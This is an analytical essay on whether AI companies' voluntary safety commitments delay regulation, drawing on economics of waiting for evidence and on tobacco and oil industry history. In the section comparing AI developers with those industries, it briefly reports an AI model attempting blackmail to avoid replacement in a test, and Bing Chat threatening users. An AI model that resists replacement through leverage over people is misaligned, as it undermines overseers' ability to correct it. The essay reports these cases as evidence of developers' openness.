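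Relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much tougher government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. This is good evidence for one step in the claim that voluntary commitments delay regulation, because an experiment can isolate how people react to a promise, which is rarely possible when studying the history of a bill. The finding about officials matters most for AI, because a few legislators and civil servants may decide the outcome of a technical bill that most voters have never heard of.

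The experiments measured support for regulation, though, and a change in support may not change a law. They also don't show whether support fell more than it should have. Someone who wants a weaker law after companies have fixed part of the problem may be reasoning in the same way as the agency in Fleckinger and Glachant's model. To show that people were mistaken, an experimenter would have to compare the drop in support with how much the voluntary programme achieved. People may also react differently to AI frameworks, which are harder to judge than a promise to stop using a chemical.

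The designers of if-then commitments wanted every leading developer to join, so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones. Wildeford describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by cutting corners whatever the others do. Full participation helps solve that problem, but it also makes people least likely to ask for a law.

### When a promise becomes a law

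Defenders reply that many laws began as voluntary standards. Wildeford says this of aviation, but he doesn't trace any particular rule from an airline's practice to federal law.

Renée Cordes reports that the Auto-Oil programme, which the European Union later wrote into law, began with European car makers' pledges to reduce air pollution. Cordes also reports critics' view that such informal arrangements merely give industry a chance to avoid legislation. The case shows that a pledge can lead to a law, but not whether the law would have come sooner or been stricter without the pledge.

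A promise can also show legislators that a rule would cost less than they feared. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol, an international agreement, required countries to halve production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, by 1999. The next year the leading producer, DuPont, volunteered to stop making CFCs entirely by the same date, and in 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000. Lyon writes in his *Regulation* article that many people credited DuPont with bringing about the stricter standard, since it is hard to call a ban impossible when a company can give up the product voluntarily. DuPont was also ahead in developing alternatives and stood to gain most from a ban. But new scientific evidence had appeared in March 1988, before DuPont's pledge, and might have led governments to tighten the rules anyway.

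Early action can also give companies a reason to support a law. The aluminium producer Alcoa had already cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5 percent from their 1990 level when it decided to testify in favour of mandatory climate legislation. It wanted the government to take past cuts into account when handing out emissions permits under the law. An AI developer that has already paid for strong security might likewise support a law that requires its rivals to pay for it.

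A law based on a company's framework may be weaker than the law it replaces. In the running example, suppose the framework raises the chance of a law to 70 percent, but the new law costs the developer only 70 and is worth 150 to the public. The developer's expected cost is 10 + 0.7 × 70 = 59, slightly less than the 60 it faced before. The public's expected benefit is 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 50 = 120, the same as before. If the new law were worth less than 150, the public would be worse off, even though legislators had turned the company's promises into binding rules.

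So defenders need to show both that a law borrowed from a framework and that it compares well with the bill legislators were considering, or would probably have considered without the framework.

### Telling the two effects apart

The timing of a promise is a poor guide to its effect. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies reduced their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, grew. That fits the idea that voluntary action substitutes for a law, but a company that hoped to shape a law would also act when one looked likely. The company's behavior after the threat fades is better evidence, although competition might make even a sincere company back away from its promise.

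It also matters whether the bill could still have passed when the promise was made. Böhringer and Rutherford report that campaigns for voluntary agreements led several wealthy countries to suspend plans for taxes on carbon dioxide, a clear case of promises replacing law if the taxes would otherwise have passed. In the United States, by contrast, the Clinton administration floated several energy taxes in 1993, abandoned them by June in response to fierce opposition, and only later that year presented a climate plan built on subsidies and voluntary programmes. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that governments may use such programmes as weak tools when political opposition has already made a tax infeasible.

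Even then, a voluntary programme might have some influence before it exists. Lyon's 2003 article points out that companies have more reason to fight a tax if they expect a subsidised programme to replace it. A researcher would therefore want to know what lobbyists and legislators expected during the debate, as well as what happened afterwards. Private notes showing that a legislator dropped a bill because of companies' promises would be more convincing than a speech giving the same reason, because a legislator who opposed the bill all along might use the promises as an excuse.

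A law's wording can be evidence that a company's framework served as its template, especially if the law uses thresholds or procedures that first appeared in that framework. Researchers should then compare the law's penalties and duties with those in earlier drafts.

Ideally, researchers would compare similar governments with and without promises from developers. This is difficult for AI because the same few developers sell to much of the world and publish their frameworks publicly. A promise that a company makes in one country can lead legislators in another to feel less pressure to legislate, or to copy a useful clause.

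Researchers also have to say which law they mean. A legislature might drop a bill making developers liable for harm and pass one requiring them to publish their safety plans, citing the same framework both times. The framework would be a substitute for the liability law and a template for the disclosure law. Whether the public gained would depend on how much each law was worth and how likely the liability bill had been to pass.

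## When waiting for more evidence is reasonable

In the examples so far, everyone knew the law would be worth 200 to the public. Legislators considering an AI bill rarely know a law's value so precisely, because they can't be sure the danger is real. They may know more in a year or two, and a law they pass now may be hard to undo. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the 1970s, and their work provides the best theoretical case for the evidence-first position, though it applies well only to some rules.

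### The value of deciding later

The theory began with conservation, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the decision to develop wild land that nobody could later restore, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) sets out the simplest version, in which a planner decides in each of two periods whether to develop the land, and learns between them how much preserving it is worth. Land developed in the first period stays developed in the second.

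Suppose that in the second period developing the land would be worth 6, while preserving it would be worth either 10 or nothing, with equal chances. A planner who compares only the averages, 6 and 5, decides to develop. A planner who waits to learn what preservation is worth will preserve the land half the time, for 10, and otherwise develop it, for 6, which averages 8. Being able to decide later is therefore worth 2, so the planner should wait even if developing immediately would bring in an extra 1 in the first period.

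Fisher writes *B*(0, θ) for the second-period benefit of preserving the land and *B*(1, θ) for that of developing it, where θ stands for whatever the planner doesn't yet know. With E for an average over the possibilities, the option value is

E[max{*B*(0, θ), *B*(1, θ)}] − max{E[*B*(0, θ)], E[*B*(1, θ)]}.

The first term is the average result of choosing after the news, and the second is the best average result of choosing before it. The difference can't be negative, because the planner can ignore the news. A planner who doesn't mind risk can still gain from waiting, but waiting gains nothing if the planner will know no more next year than today.

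Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient control in such cases would generally involve "some restriction of the activity". They meant development, so their original argument favours restraining industry early. Someone who uses it to justify delaying an AI law has to treat the law, rather than development, as the step that is hard to reverse.

### When the rule is hard to undo

Irreversibility can also be a legitimate reason to wait. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis notes that a policy's costs can be irreversible too, for instance when companies buy equipment that has only one use. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) gives the example of a power company that has to install scrubbers on its coal plants and can't recover the money if the pollution later proves harmless. Permanent damage to an ecosystem can't be undone either, and Pindyck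 writes that the two irreversibilities "work in opposite directions". Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares acting now with never acting, so it is too favourable to policies with sunk costs and too harsh on those that prevent permanent damage.

In Pindyck's simplest model, the future cost of pollution drifts unpredictably and society can never recover what it spends on stopping emissions. A government should then wait until the damage reaches γ/(γ − 1) times its ordinary break-even level, where γ is always above 1 and falls as the future becomes less predictable. The threshold is 1.5 times the break-even level if γ is 3 and twice that level if γ is 2, so more uncertainty justifies more waiting. This is probably the best formal result that a defender of the evidence-first position could cite, although pollution in the model does its damage gradually, and a government that acts late can still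 stop adding to it.

Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, adds that political inflexibility makes rules hard to reverse. He says this inflexibility and sunk costs often matter more than the irreversibility of environmental damage. He re-examines that result for damage that begins at a tipping point, which is closer to what people fear from AI.

AI regulation could have sunk costs of this kind. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability. Repealing a mistaken AI law wouldn't bring back research that companies had abandoned because of it. But nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, so a legislature may face irreversible effects whether it regulates or waits.

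### An example over two periods

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a type of AI model is dangerous. If it is, it causes harm *H* in each period without regulation. A permanent rule would cost 10 a period and prevent all the harm, so adopting it now costs 20 over two periods.

If the legislature waits, the expected harm in the first period is 0.2*H*. If the model is dangerous, there is a 50% chance that people detect this after the first period, and the legislature then adopts the rule for the second. The probability that the model is dangerous and detected is 0.1, and the rule costs 10, so this adds 1 to the expected loss. There is also a 0.1 probability that the model is dangerous and nobody notices, which adds 0.1*H*. The total expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.3*H* + 1.

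The legislature could also start with a disclosure rule that costs 1 and raises the detection rate to 90 percent. It would then adopt the full rule with probability 0.18 and miss the danger with probability 0.02. The total is 1 + 0.2*H* + 1.8 + 0.02*H*, or 0.22*H* + 2.8.

| Policy | Expected cost | If *H* = 60 | If *H* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never regulate | 0.4*H* | 24 | 40 |
| Adopt the permanent rule now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
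| Wait, and regulate if someone detects danger | 0.3*H* + 1 | 19 | 31 |
| Require disclosure, and regulate if someone detects danger | 0.22*H* + 2.8 | 16 | 24.8 |

With *H* at 60, the permanent rule beats never regulating, so the legislature would adopt it if the choice were now or never. Waiting is still slightly better, because it usually avoids imposing a rule that wasn't needed. With *H* at 100, waiting allows too much harm in the first period, and the legislature should act at once. Waiting beats acting now only when *H* is below about 63. Requiring disclosure first beats acting now when *H* is below about 78, and beats waiting without disclosure when *H* is above 22.5.

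The example leaves out false alarms. If the disclosure rule made 10 percent of safe models look dangerous, it would add 0.8 to the expected cost, which wouldn't change the ranking at either value of *H*. The example also ignores discounting, and it assumes that the rule works perfectly and that the legislature acts only on a detected danger. The last assumption is slightly wrong when *H* is 100. After a quiet first period, there would still be a one in nine chance of danger, which is enough to justify the rule, and adopting it then would cut the cost of waiting from 31 to 30.

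The assumption that the rule is permanent matters more. Suppose the rule lapsed after one period unless someone had detected danger, and people learned as much with it in force as they would by waiting. It would then cost 10 + 1 + 0.1*H*, or 17 when *H* is 60, which is less than waiting would cost. A legislator who objects that AI law is hard to reverse could therefore ask for an expiry date instead of a delay.

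Irreversible harm also changes the answer. If a dangerous model released in the first period keeps doing the same harm in the second regardless of the law, the total loss from waiting is 0.4*H*, or 24 when *H* is 60. Acting now is then the best choice, with a loss of 20. The disclosure rule would bring the total to 25, because the information would arrive too late to help.

### Where the evidence comes from

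The example also assumes that people learn at the same rate whatever they do with AI. Two recent models treat learning in more detail. In Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, society can learn about a technology's risks over time, and gradual adoption is best. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress calls for slower adoption. Gans finds that the conclusion depends on how regulators learn. If they discover harms mainly by watching AI in use, there is a case for adopting it sooner, and a stronger one if society can withdraw it afterwards.

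Each approach suits some harms better than others. An employer can discover that a hiring tool is biased by using it, and then stop using it. But it would be too dangerous to learn through use that an AI model helps people make biological weapons.

Even a society that is certain to learn more about a risk should not necessarily wait. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) compares two societies that consume a possibly toxic substance whose damage builds up over time. Both face the same risk, but only one expects scientists to learn more about it. That society has a reason to "learn then act", since it can match its later efforts to the true danger. It also has a reason to "act then learn". Because it plans to respond to what scientists find, its future exposure will vary more, and it may want to cut back early as a precaution.

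Which reason is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. Gollier and colleagues find that better information justifies earlier prevention only if prudence, a measure of how much people save when their future becomes riskier, is more than twice their aversion to risk. In the most common family of models, this requires a standard measure called relative risk aversion to be below 1, and published estimates range from 0.1 to 100.

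In one numerical example that meets the condition, better information cut the ideal early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when society couldn't remove the accumulated toxin. With other attitudes to risk, better information can justify consuming more. So the claim that we will know more soon is not enough by itself to support either side.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

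The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, but may leave society open to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report doesn't recommend a particular way to resolve the dilemma.

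In September 2024, days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues published the best-known call for a high standard of evidence, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that a significant law passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They wanted research on everything from scams to extreme risks, comparing AI with existing tools such as search engines. They also thought the computing thresholds in American and European rules lacked solid evidence.

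But they asked for more than research. They favoured greater transparency from developers and suggested that a registry of capable models might help. They expected much riskier models in the near future and wanted an early-warning system set up "as soon as possible" so that society could respond before a model crossed a predefined red line. Still, they never specified which policies count as "highly committal", so a legislator who opposes every AI bill can quote the standard while ignoring their other recommendations.

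Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reasonably suggested that people who sincerely want evidence-based regulation should name the findings that would lead them to support action. Anyone who refuses may just want to prevent regulation.

In July 2025 the same seventeen authors, joined by three others, published a fuller statement that dealt with some of these problems. They conceded that tobacco companies had used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation, and that oil companies had misled the public about climate change despite their internal reports. They wanted governments to require large developers to disclose their safety practices publicly, and to protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They also pointed out that standards of evidence differ between fields, since health officials rely on trials and observational data, while economic policymakers also accept theory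 and forecasts. This concession matters for AI because no trial can measure a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

### Why the existing evidence may mislead

Casper and colleagues object that a legislature waiting for evidence will get a skewed sample of it, partly because companies choose what to reveal. In February 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other researchers couldn't learn from the incident.

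Researchers also study what they can measure. They can easily check whether training has stopped a language model from openly insulting a group, but subtler biases in the model's associations can survive that training. Casper and colleagues cite a finding by Ren and colleagues that many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general capability. A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before the one that destroyed it, and those successes made engineers more willing to neglect warnings.

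The remaining biases concern who does the research. Casper and colleagues note that most AI researchers come from a few countries and may overlook harms that matter elsewhere, such as those involving caste in India. Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential machine-learning papers and found that the values in them overwhelmingly concerned performance, and far less often users' rights or ethics. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.

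These examples give good reason to doubt that a lack of evidence means a lack of danger. They don't show how large the resulting error is, or even that it always leads people to underestimate the danger, since researchers who worry about AI also choose what to study.

Casper and colleagues found that the 2024 call for evidence didn't disclose for-profit affiliations of five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies. In October 2024 the authors added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but they didn't say what those were. The 2025 statement does name many such ties. The ties matter most where the authors judge how well anyone understands the risks, since most legislators have to take that judgment on trust.

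### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues' main proposal depends on the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these help produce the missing evidence.

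The argument about computing thresholds also depends on what happens when a model crosses one. A ban based on computing power could stop harmless models, but if developers only have to register those models with the government, a badly chosen threshold would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork.

They list fifteen objectives, mostly documentation duties. Developers would register their most capable models and report on risk assessments, security, computing resources and shutdown procedures. They would also monitor models after release and report serious incidents. Independent assessors would examine the models, and the law would protect whistleblowers. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks, and AI-generated content would carry labels.

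Some of the objectives are meant to stop the paperwork from becoming a formality. The public would see redacted versions of the documents, and courts could compare a developer's documents with its competitors'. At present, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible defect could later help the other side in a lawsuit. A legal duty to document dangers would make it illegal to leave them unrecorded.

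They then checked seven jurisdictions against the list. These are the totals for February 2025:

| Jurisdiction | In place | Partly in place | Proposed, in full or part | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

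The only measure in place in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States was a government AI institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents. The table predates California's SB 53, and it records whether a measure exists but not how well it is enforced. Still, most of these governments were far from adopting even the less burdensome rules that would help them find out whether they needed stricter regulation.

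Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that developers might find fifteen duties too burdensome. They reply that the largest developers have already publicly promised to carry out the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. Here a voluntary promise serves as a template for a law. The second objection is that companies might fear disclosure will lead to stricter rules or liability. Casper and colleagues accept that it might, but only if the information persuades policymakers, and they see no good reason to keep a democracy from learning about the products it uses.

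They don't answer a third objection, which follows from the models of voluntary action. A disclosure law can itself reassure legislators enough that they drop a stronger bill. In the two-period example, disclosure prevents harm at low cost because the legislature reliably acts on what it learns. If the legislature never acted, the disclosure rule would cost 1 and prevent no harm, however much it revealed.

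### What a sound if-then rule needs

An if-then rule is also a way of waiting for more evidence, but the response is decided in advance. For this to work, people must be able to tell that the threshold has been reached before the harm occurs, the safeguards must be ready in time, and someone other than the developer must be able to check both.

Bommasani and colleagues asked for a blueprint that would allow either a model's capabilities or demonstrated harms to trigger a response. Demonstrated harm is a sensible trigger for scams, because the first cases do limited damage and regulators can learn from them. For a biological attack, the trigger has to be a capability that testers find before release, and they may miss it. CADE Project's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* lists among the report's findings that tests before release don't always predict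 how a model behaves in the real world. That is a reason for developers to leave a generous buffer below the tripwire.

Time is a separate problem. Transformer warns that if legislators start only when a model crosses a tripwire, and then need 24 months to pass a law, they may be too late. If the model crossed the tripwire a year before a dangerous release, the law would pass a year after the release. Enacting the conditional rule in advance removes the legislative delay, although engineers still need time to build the safeguards.

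Transformer favors a law that requires developers to write if-then commitments and keep them, but doesn't set the thresholds, because nobody yet knows enough to put particular ones into a statute. That fits the theory well, since legislators would have little to regret if they turned out to be wrong. It also lets developers choose the thresholds.

Outside checking is needed partly because of competition. Gollier and Treich (2003) explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy, so a legislature that waits can't count on developers to be careful in the meantime. Developers also control much of the important information. When *H* is 60 in the two-period example, the disclosure rule is worth adopting only if it raises the detection rate from 50 percent to at least 60 percent. It should raise the rate to 90 percent, but if developers concealed more than three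 quarters of the extra cases it should reveal, the public would be better off without the rule.

Independent assessors with enough access to a model could catch much of that concealment, and could also catch exaggeration. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, warn that interested parties may exploit a lack of scientific evidence, and that others can misuse precaution for demagogy or protectionism. An assessor paid by neither the developer nor its rivals has less reason to do either.

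## Tobacco and oil companies' calls for more research

For about 45 years, American cigarette makers told the public that nobody had proved smoking harmful and that more research would settle the matter. Oil companies later made a similar case about climate change. Casper and colleagues call this the "Deny and Delay Playbook" and also find it in the debates over acid rain and the ozone layer. They mix old quotations about tobacco and climate with recent ones about AI and invite readers to guess which is which. Similar wording is weak evidence of dishonesty, because honest people also ask for more research. The companies' internal documents are more useful because they show what executives and their advisers knew and wanted at the time.

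### The cigarette makers' research committee

Researchers published solid evidence linking smoking with lung cancer in 1950, *Reader's Digest* reported it to a mass audience in 1952, and by 1953 cigarette sales were falling. On 14 December 1953 the heads of almost every major manufacturer except Liggett met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, and they met their public relations advisers the next day, according to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*. John W. Hill, who ran the advisers' firm, Hill and Knowlton, persuaded the executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*.

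The Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* appeared on 4 January 1954 as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers, with an estimated 43 million readers. In it, the tobacco companies said that experiments on mice were not regarded as conclusive and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also promised to pay for research "into all phases of tobacco use and health" through the new committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

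This position had some justification in early 1954, when much of the evidence consisted of statistics and animal tests. A lawyer for the industry later recalled that many of its officials had expected the cancer claims to prove false. Some of the industry's own scientists already disagreed. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed 78 papers in 1953 and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958, after a tour of leading researchers in the United States and Canada, a British American Tobacco scientist reported that all but one believed that smoking caused lung cancer.

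PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* describes a July 1963 memo in which Brown & Williamson's general counsel assessed the damage that a coming government report on smoking might do to the industry. PBS considers the memo critically important because it indicates that top executives knew of the dangers of smoking by then.

By 1986 the committee had provided more than $130 million for research that produced nearly 2,600 papers. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, accept that much of this work was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers, who often controlled the funding, refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They looked for projects that might link lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds. In a 1989 survey of the Council's grantees, only one in six said their work had anything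 to do with smoking and health.

Clarence Cook Little, who chaired the scientific advisory board, testified in a 1960 lawsuit that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had ever proved that smoke caused cancer. He refused to fund animal experiments because he thought they were relevant only to animals, and the committee sponsored no epidemiology, the study of disease patterns across populations. That excluded the two main kinds of evidence then available. A controlled experiment to test whether smoke gave people cancer would have been more direct but unethical.

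The most famous document from this history is a 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal with the sentence "Doubt is our product". According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, the writer, probably a marketing manager, considered doubt the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The proposal was for cigarette advertisements with text about smoking and health, so it is good evidence of how one company thought about advertising but little evidence of why the industry paid for research.

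A less famous memo from 1972 is more relevant and is unusually direct evidence of motive. Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described the industry's strategy over nearly twenty years to the group's president. The industry had created doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it", defended the right to smoke, and encouraged "objective scientific research as the only way to resolve the question". Panzer thought this had worked well in court and in politics but was failing with the public, who needed believable alternative explanations for lung cancer.

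### The law Congress passed

On 11 January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Congress responded with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 27 July 1965, which required every pack to carry a warning that smoking might be hazardous. The Act also protected the companies from stronger warnings. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009) explains that nobody could require a different health statement on the pack, or any health statement in advertisements for properly labelled cigarettes. The Federal Trade Commission could not require warnings in advertising until mid-1969.

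When that ban was about to expire, the commission proposed an advertising warning. Congress strengthened the warning on packs but blocked the commission for another two years. It also widened federal preemption, barring states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising of labelled cigarettes. Decades later, in 1992, a plurality of the Supreme Court read the new wording as barring some lawsuits over inadequate warnings in advertisements. The court later used it to strike down a Massachusetts rule against outdoor cigarette advertisements within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. States could still ban sales to minors and smoking in public places.

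A mild federal law helped keep out stricter state rules, even after the main scientific question had an official answer. This differs from forestalling, because Congress blocked the states by statute. But the two can work together if companies use doubt to weaken a law and then benefit when it stops others from setting stricter rules.

Cigarette makers also used voluntary agreements, which resemble AI safety frameworks more closely than their research funding does. The Congressional Research Service notes that they agreed a few times to disclose nicotine levels in place of rules the Federal Trade Commission would have imposed. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document for a major British-based tobacco company. The document showed that companies knew voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing did not work. They promoted the agreements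 anyway, to keep out mandatory rules and improve their access to governments, and then quietly got around them. After British companies agreed to restrict their marketing to children, researchers found that many children still saw it.

### Oil companies and the Kyoto Protocol

Exxon began studying the warming effect of carbon dioxide in the late 1970s. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) gathered every known global warming projection that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 and compared them with what happened. Between 63 and 83 percent of the projections were accurate. The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, about the same as those from independent academic and government models. The scientists also correctly dismissed a coming ice age and predicted when human-caused warming would become detectable.

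In public, Exxon exaggerated uncertainties, criticised climate models and feigned ignorance about when human-caused warming would be measurable, Supran says in the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew decades* (2023). In 2017, he and Oreskes compared 187 of the company's documents. About 80 percent of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, while about 80 percent of the paid newspaper columns expressed doubt.

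An ExxonMobil spokesman replied that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*. This is partly fair, because Exxon's scientists published some of their work in academic journals, but it doesn't explain why the company told newspaper readers something different.

Oil companies also worked through industry groups. Fossil fuel producers, car makers and other manufacturers ran the Global Climate Coalition from 1989 to 2002. It argued that the science was too uncertain to justify mandatory cuts in emissions. In 1995 its own technical advisers drafted a primer that acknowledged that the basic science of the greenhouse effect "cannot be denied" and rejected the main alternative theories. The coalition's leaders had them remove the criticism of those theories before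 the primer went out.

In December 1997 governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which required wealthy countries to cut their emissions. Two months earlier Lee Raymond, Exxon's chairman, had told an oil industry meeting in Beijing that acting in 20 years instead of immediately was highly unlikely to make a significant difference to temperatures in the middle of the next century. This was the economists' case for waiting, but it relied on the assumption that waiting would do little lasting damage. That assumption fits climate change poorly because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time.

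The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, drew up a communications plan in April 1998 with people from Exxon, Chevron and other organisations. They wrote that they would achieve "victory" when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science and when supporters of the Kyoto Protocol seemed out of touch with reality. They proposed to recruit and train scientists who had not been prominent in the climate debate. They defined success by public opinion, and named no scientific finding that would lead them to accept the protocol. The plan, which leaked the same month, is evidence of what they wanted, but not of how much of it the companies carried out.

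### How much delay the companies caused

Philip Morris did not publicly acknowledge the medical consensus on smoking until October 1999, but a few months later it told American securities regulators that it had not admitted that cigarettes cause illness. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco products in 2009, 55 years after the Frank Statement. In 2006, a federal judge found the major companies liable for racketeering and ordered them to publish corrections. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, the companies' appeals delayed the corrections until 2017 and 2018. According to Supran, Exxon continued to express public doubts about climate change until at least the early 2010s, more than 30 years after its first projections.

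These dates show how long the companies kept up their denials and how long the laws took, but not how much sooner the laws would have come if the companies had been honest. Tobacco's millions of addicted customers, its farmers' votes and its large contribution to tax revenue may also have slowed the laws. Most of the public was already unconvinced when the companies published the Frank Statement in January 1954. That month, only 41 percent of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, compared with 92 percent by 1999. Panzer's memo is some evidence that the campaign affected politics, but he worked for the lobby and was describing its own success.

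The effect of the demand for certainty on Kyoto is even harder to judge. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that set limits for wealthy countries alone or seriously harmed the American economy. A senator who accepted Exxon's internal projections could have voted the same way. President George W. Bush gave the same two reasons for opposing Kyoto in a March 2001 letter, but in that letter he also cited "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge" when he declined to regulate carbon dioxide from power plants. State Department briefing notes from that year credited the Global Climate Coalition with influencing his decision on Kyoto.

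The histories therefore give much stronger evidence of the companies' motive than of their campaigns' effect. Such expensive campaigns probably achieved something, and the briefing notes suggest that at least one worked, but nobody can say how many years of delay they caused.

### How far AI developers resemble them

Tobacco and oil companies both knew more about the dangers than they admitted, paid for research that served their interests, kept raising the standard of proof, and never committed to accepting any particular finding as enough.

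AI developers differ most clearly from tobacco and oil companies in how openly they discuss the risks of their products. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 model often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test when it faced replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI have also publicly raised their ratings of the biological weapons risk from their models. R.J. Reynolds, by contrast, left much of its data unpublished, and one of its chemists explained in 1962 that these data concerned cancer-causing compounds or patentable material.

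Still, developers don't disclose everything. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its researchers to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations teams on certain topics. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, argues that AI companies have become much more secretive since 2020. She also cites reports that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned model to a public ranking instead of the one it released.

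It would be hard to know if a developer were hiding something worse. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that litigation did not expose the motive behind tobacco companies' research funding until 1998, 44 years after the Frank Statement. No lawsuit has forced AI developers to release internal documents on that scale, so the lack of a damning memo so far is only mildly reassuring. The developers' own warnings are better evidence, because a company trying to convince people that its product was safe would have little reason to issue them.

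#### Research money

*The Grey Hoodie Project* is named after Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry programme to recruit sympathetic scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and found enough information about direct funding for 149 of them. Of these, 77 (52 percent) had received a grant or award from a large technology company. When graduate funding and past jobs, including internships, were also counted, the share with some financial tie rose to 84 percent. Of the 33 professors who had published on AI ethics, 32 had such a tie.

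Hiscott repeats the figures for professors working on AI (88 percent) and AI ethics (97 percent) as if they covered the whole faculty, but they exclude professors whose history was unknown. If none of those professors had ties, the shares would be 56 and 65 percent, still more than half. Abdalla and Abdalla also found that 10 of 17 commentaries on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with ties. All but one of the ethics workshops at a leading AI conference from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with such a tie.

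These numbers show how widely the money spread, but not whether it changed anyone's conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the companies intend to influence academics, since they have no internal documents to prove it. They think influence can happen without intent, because researchers who need grants will gradually move towards questions that funders like. They also admit that the comparison with tobacco is imperfect and that they chose it partly for the "negative gut reaction" it produces, after early readers found it hard to believe that funding could sway them.

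AI companies also spend research money differently from tobacco companies. The tobacco council mostly avoided the question it was supposed to answer, while the leading AI developers employ people to look for dangers in their own models. But the developers still choose which dangers to study, and academics who need access to a company's models may hesitate to annoy it. So the worry about who chooses the questions applies better to AI companies than the accusation that companies pay for research as a distraction.

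#### The standard of proof

Tobacco companies kept asking for more evidence that smoking was harmful, even as that evidence grew stronger. As late as 1998, an R.J. Reynolds scientist testified that nobody had scientifically established that smoking by itself caused disease. The European Environment Agency describes how, from the 1970s, the companies also reused their earlier methods to dispute the risks of second-hand smoke.

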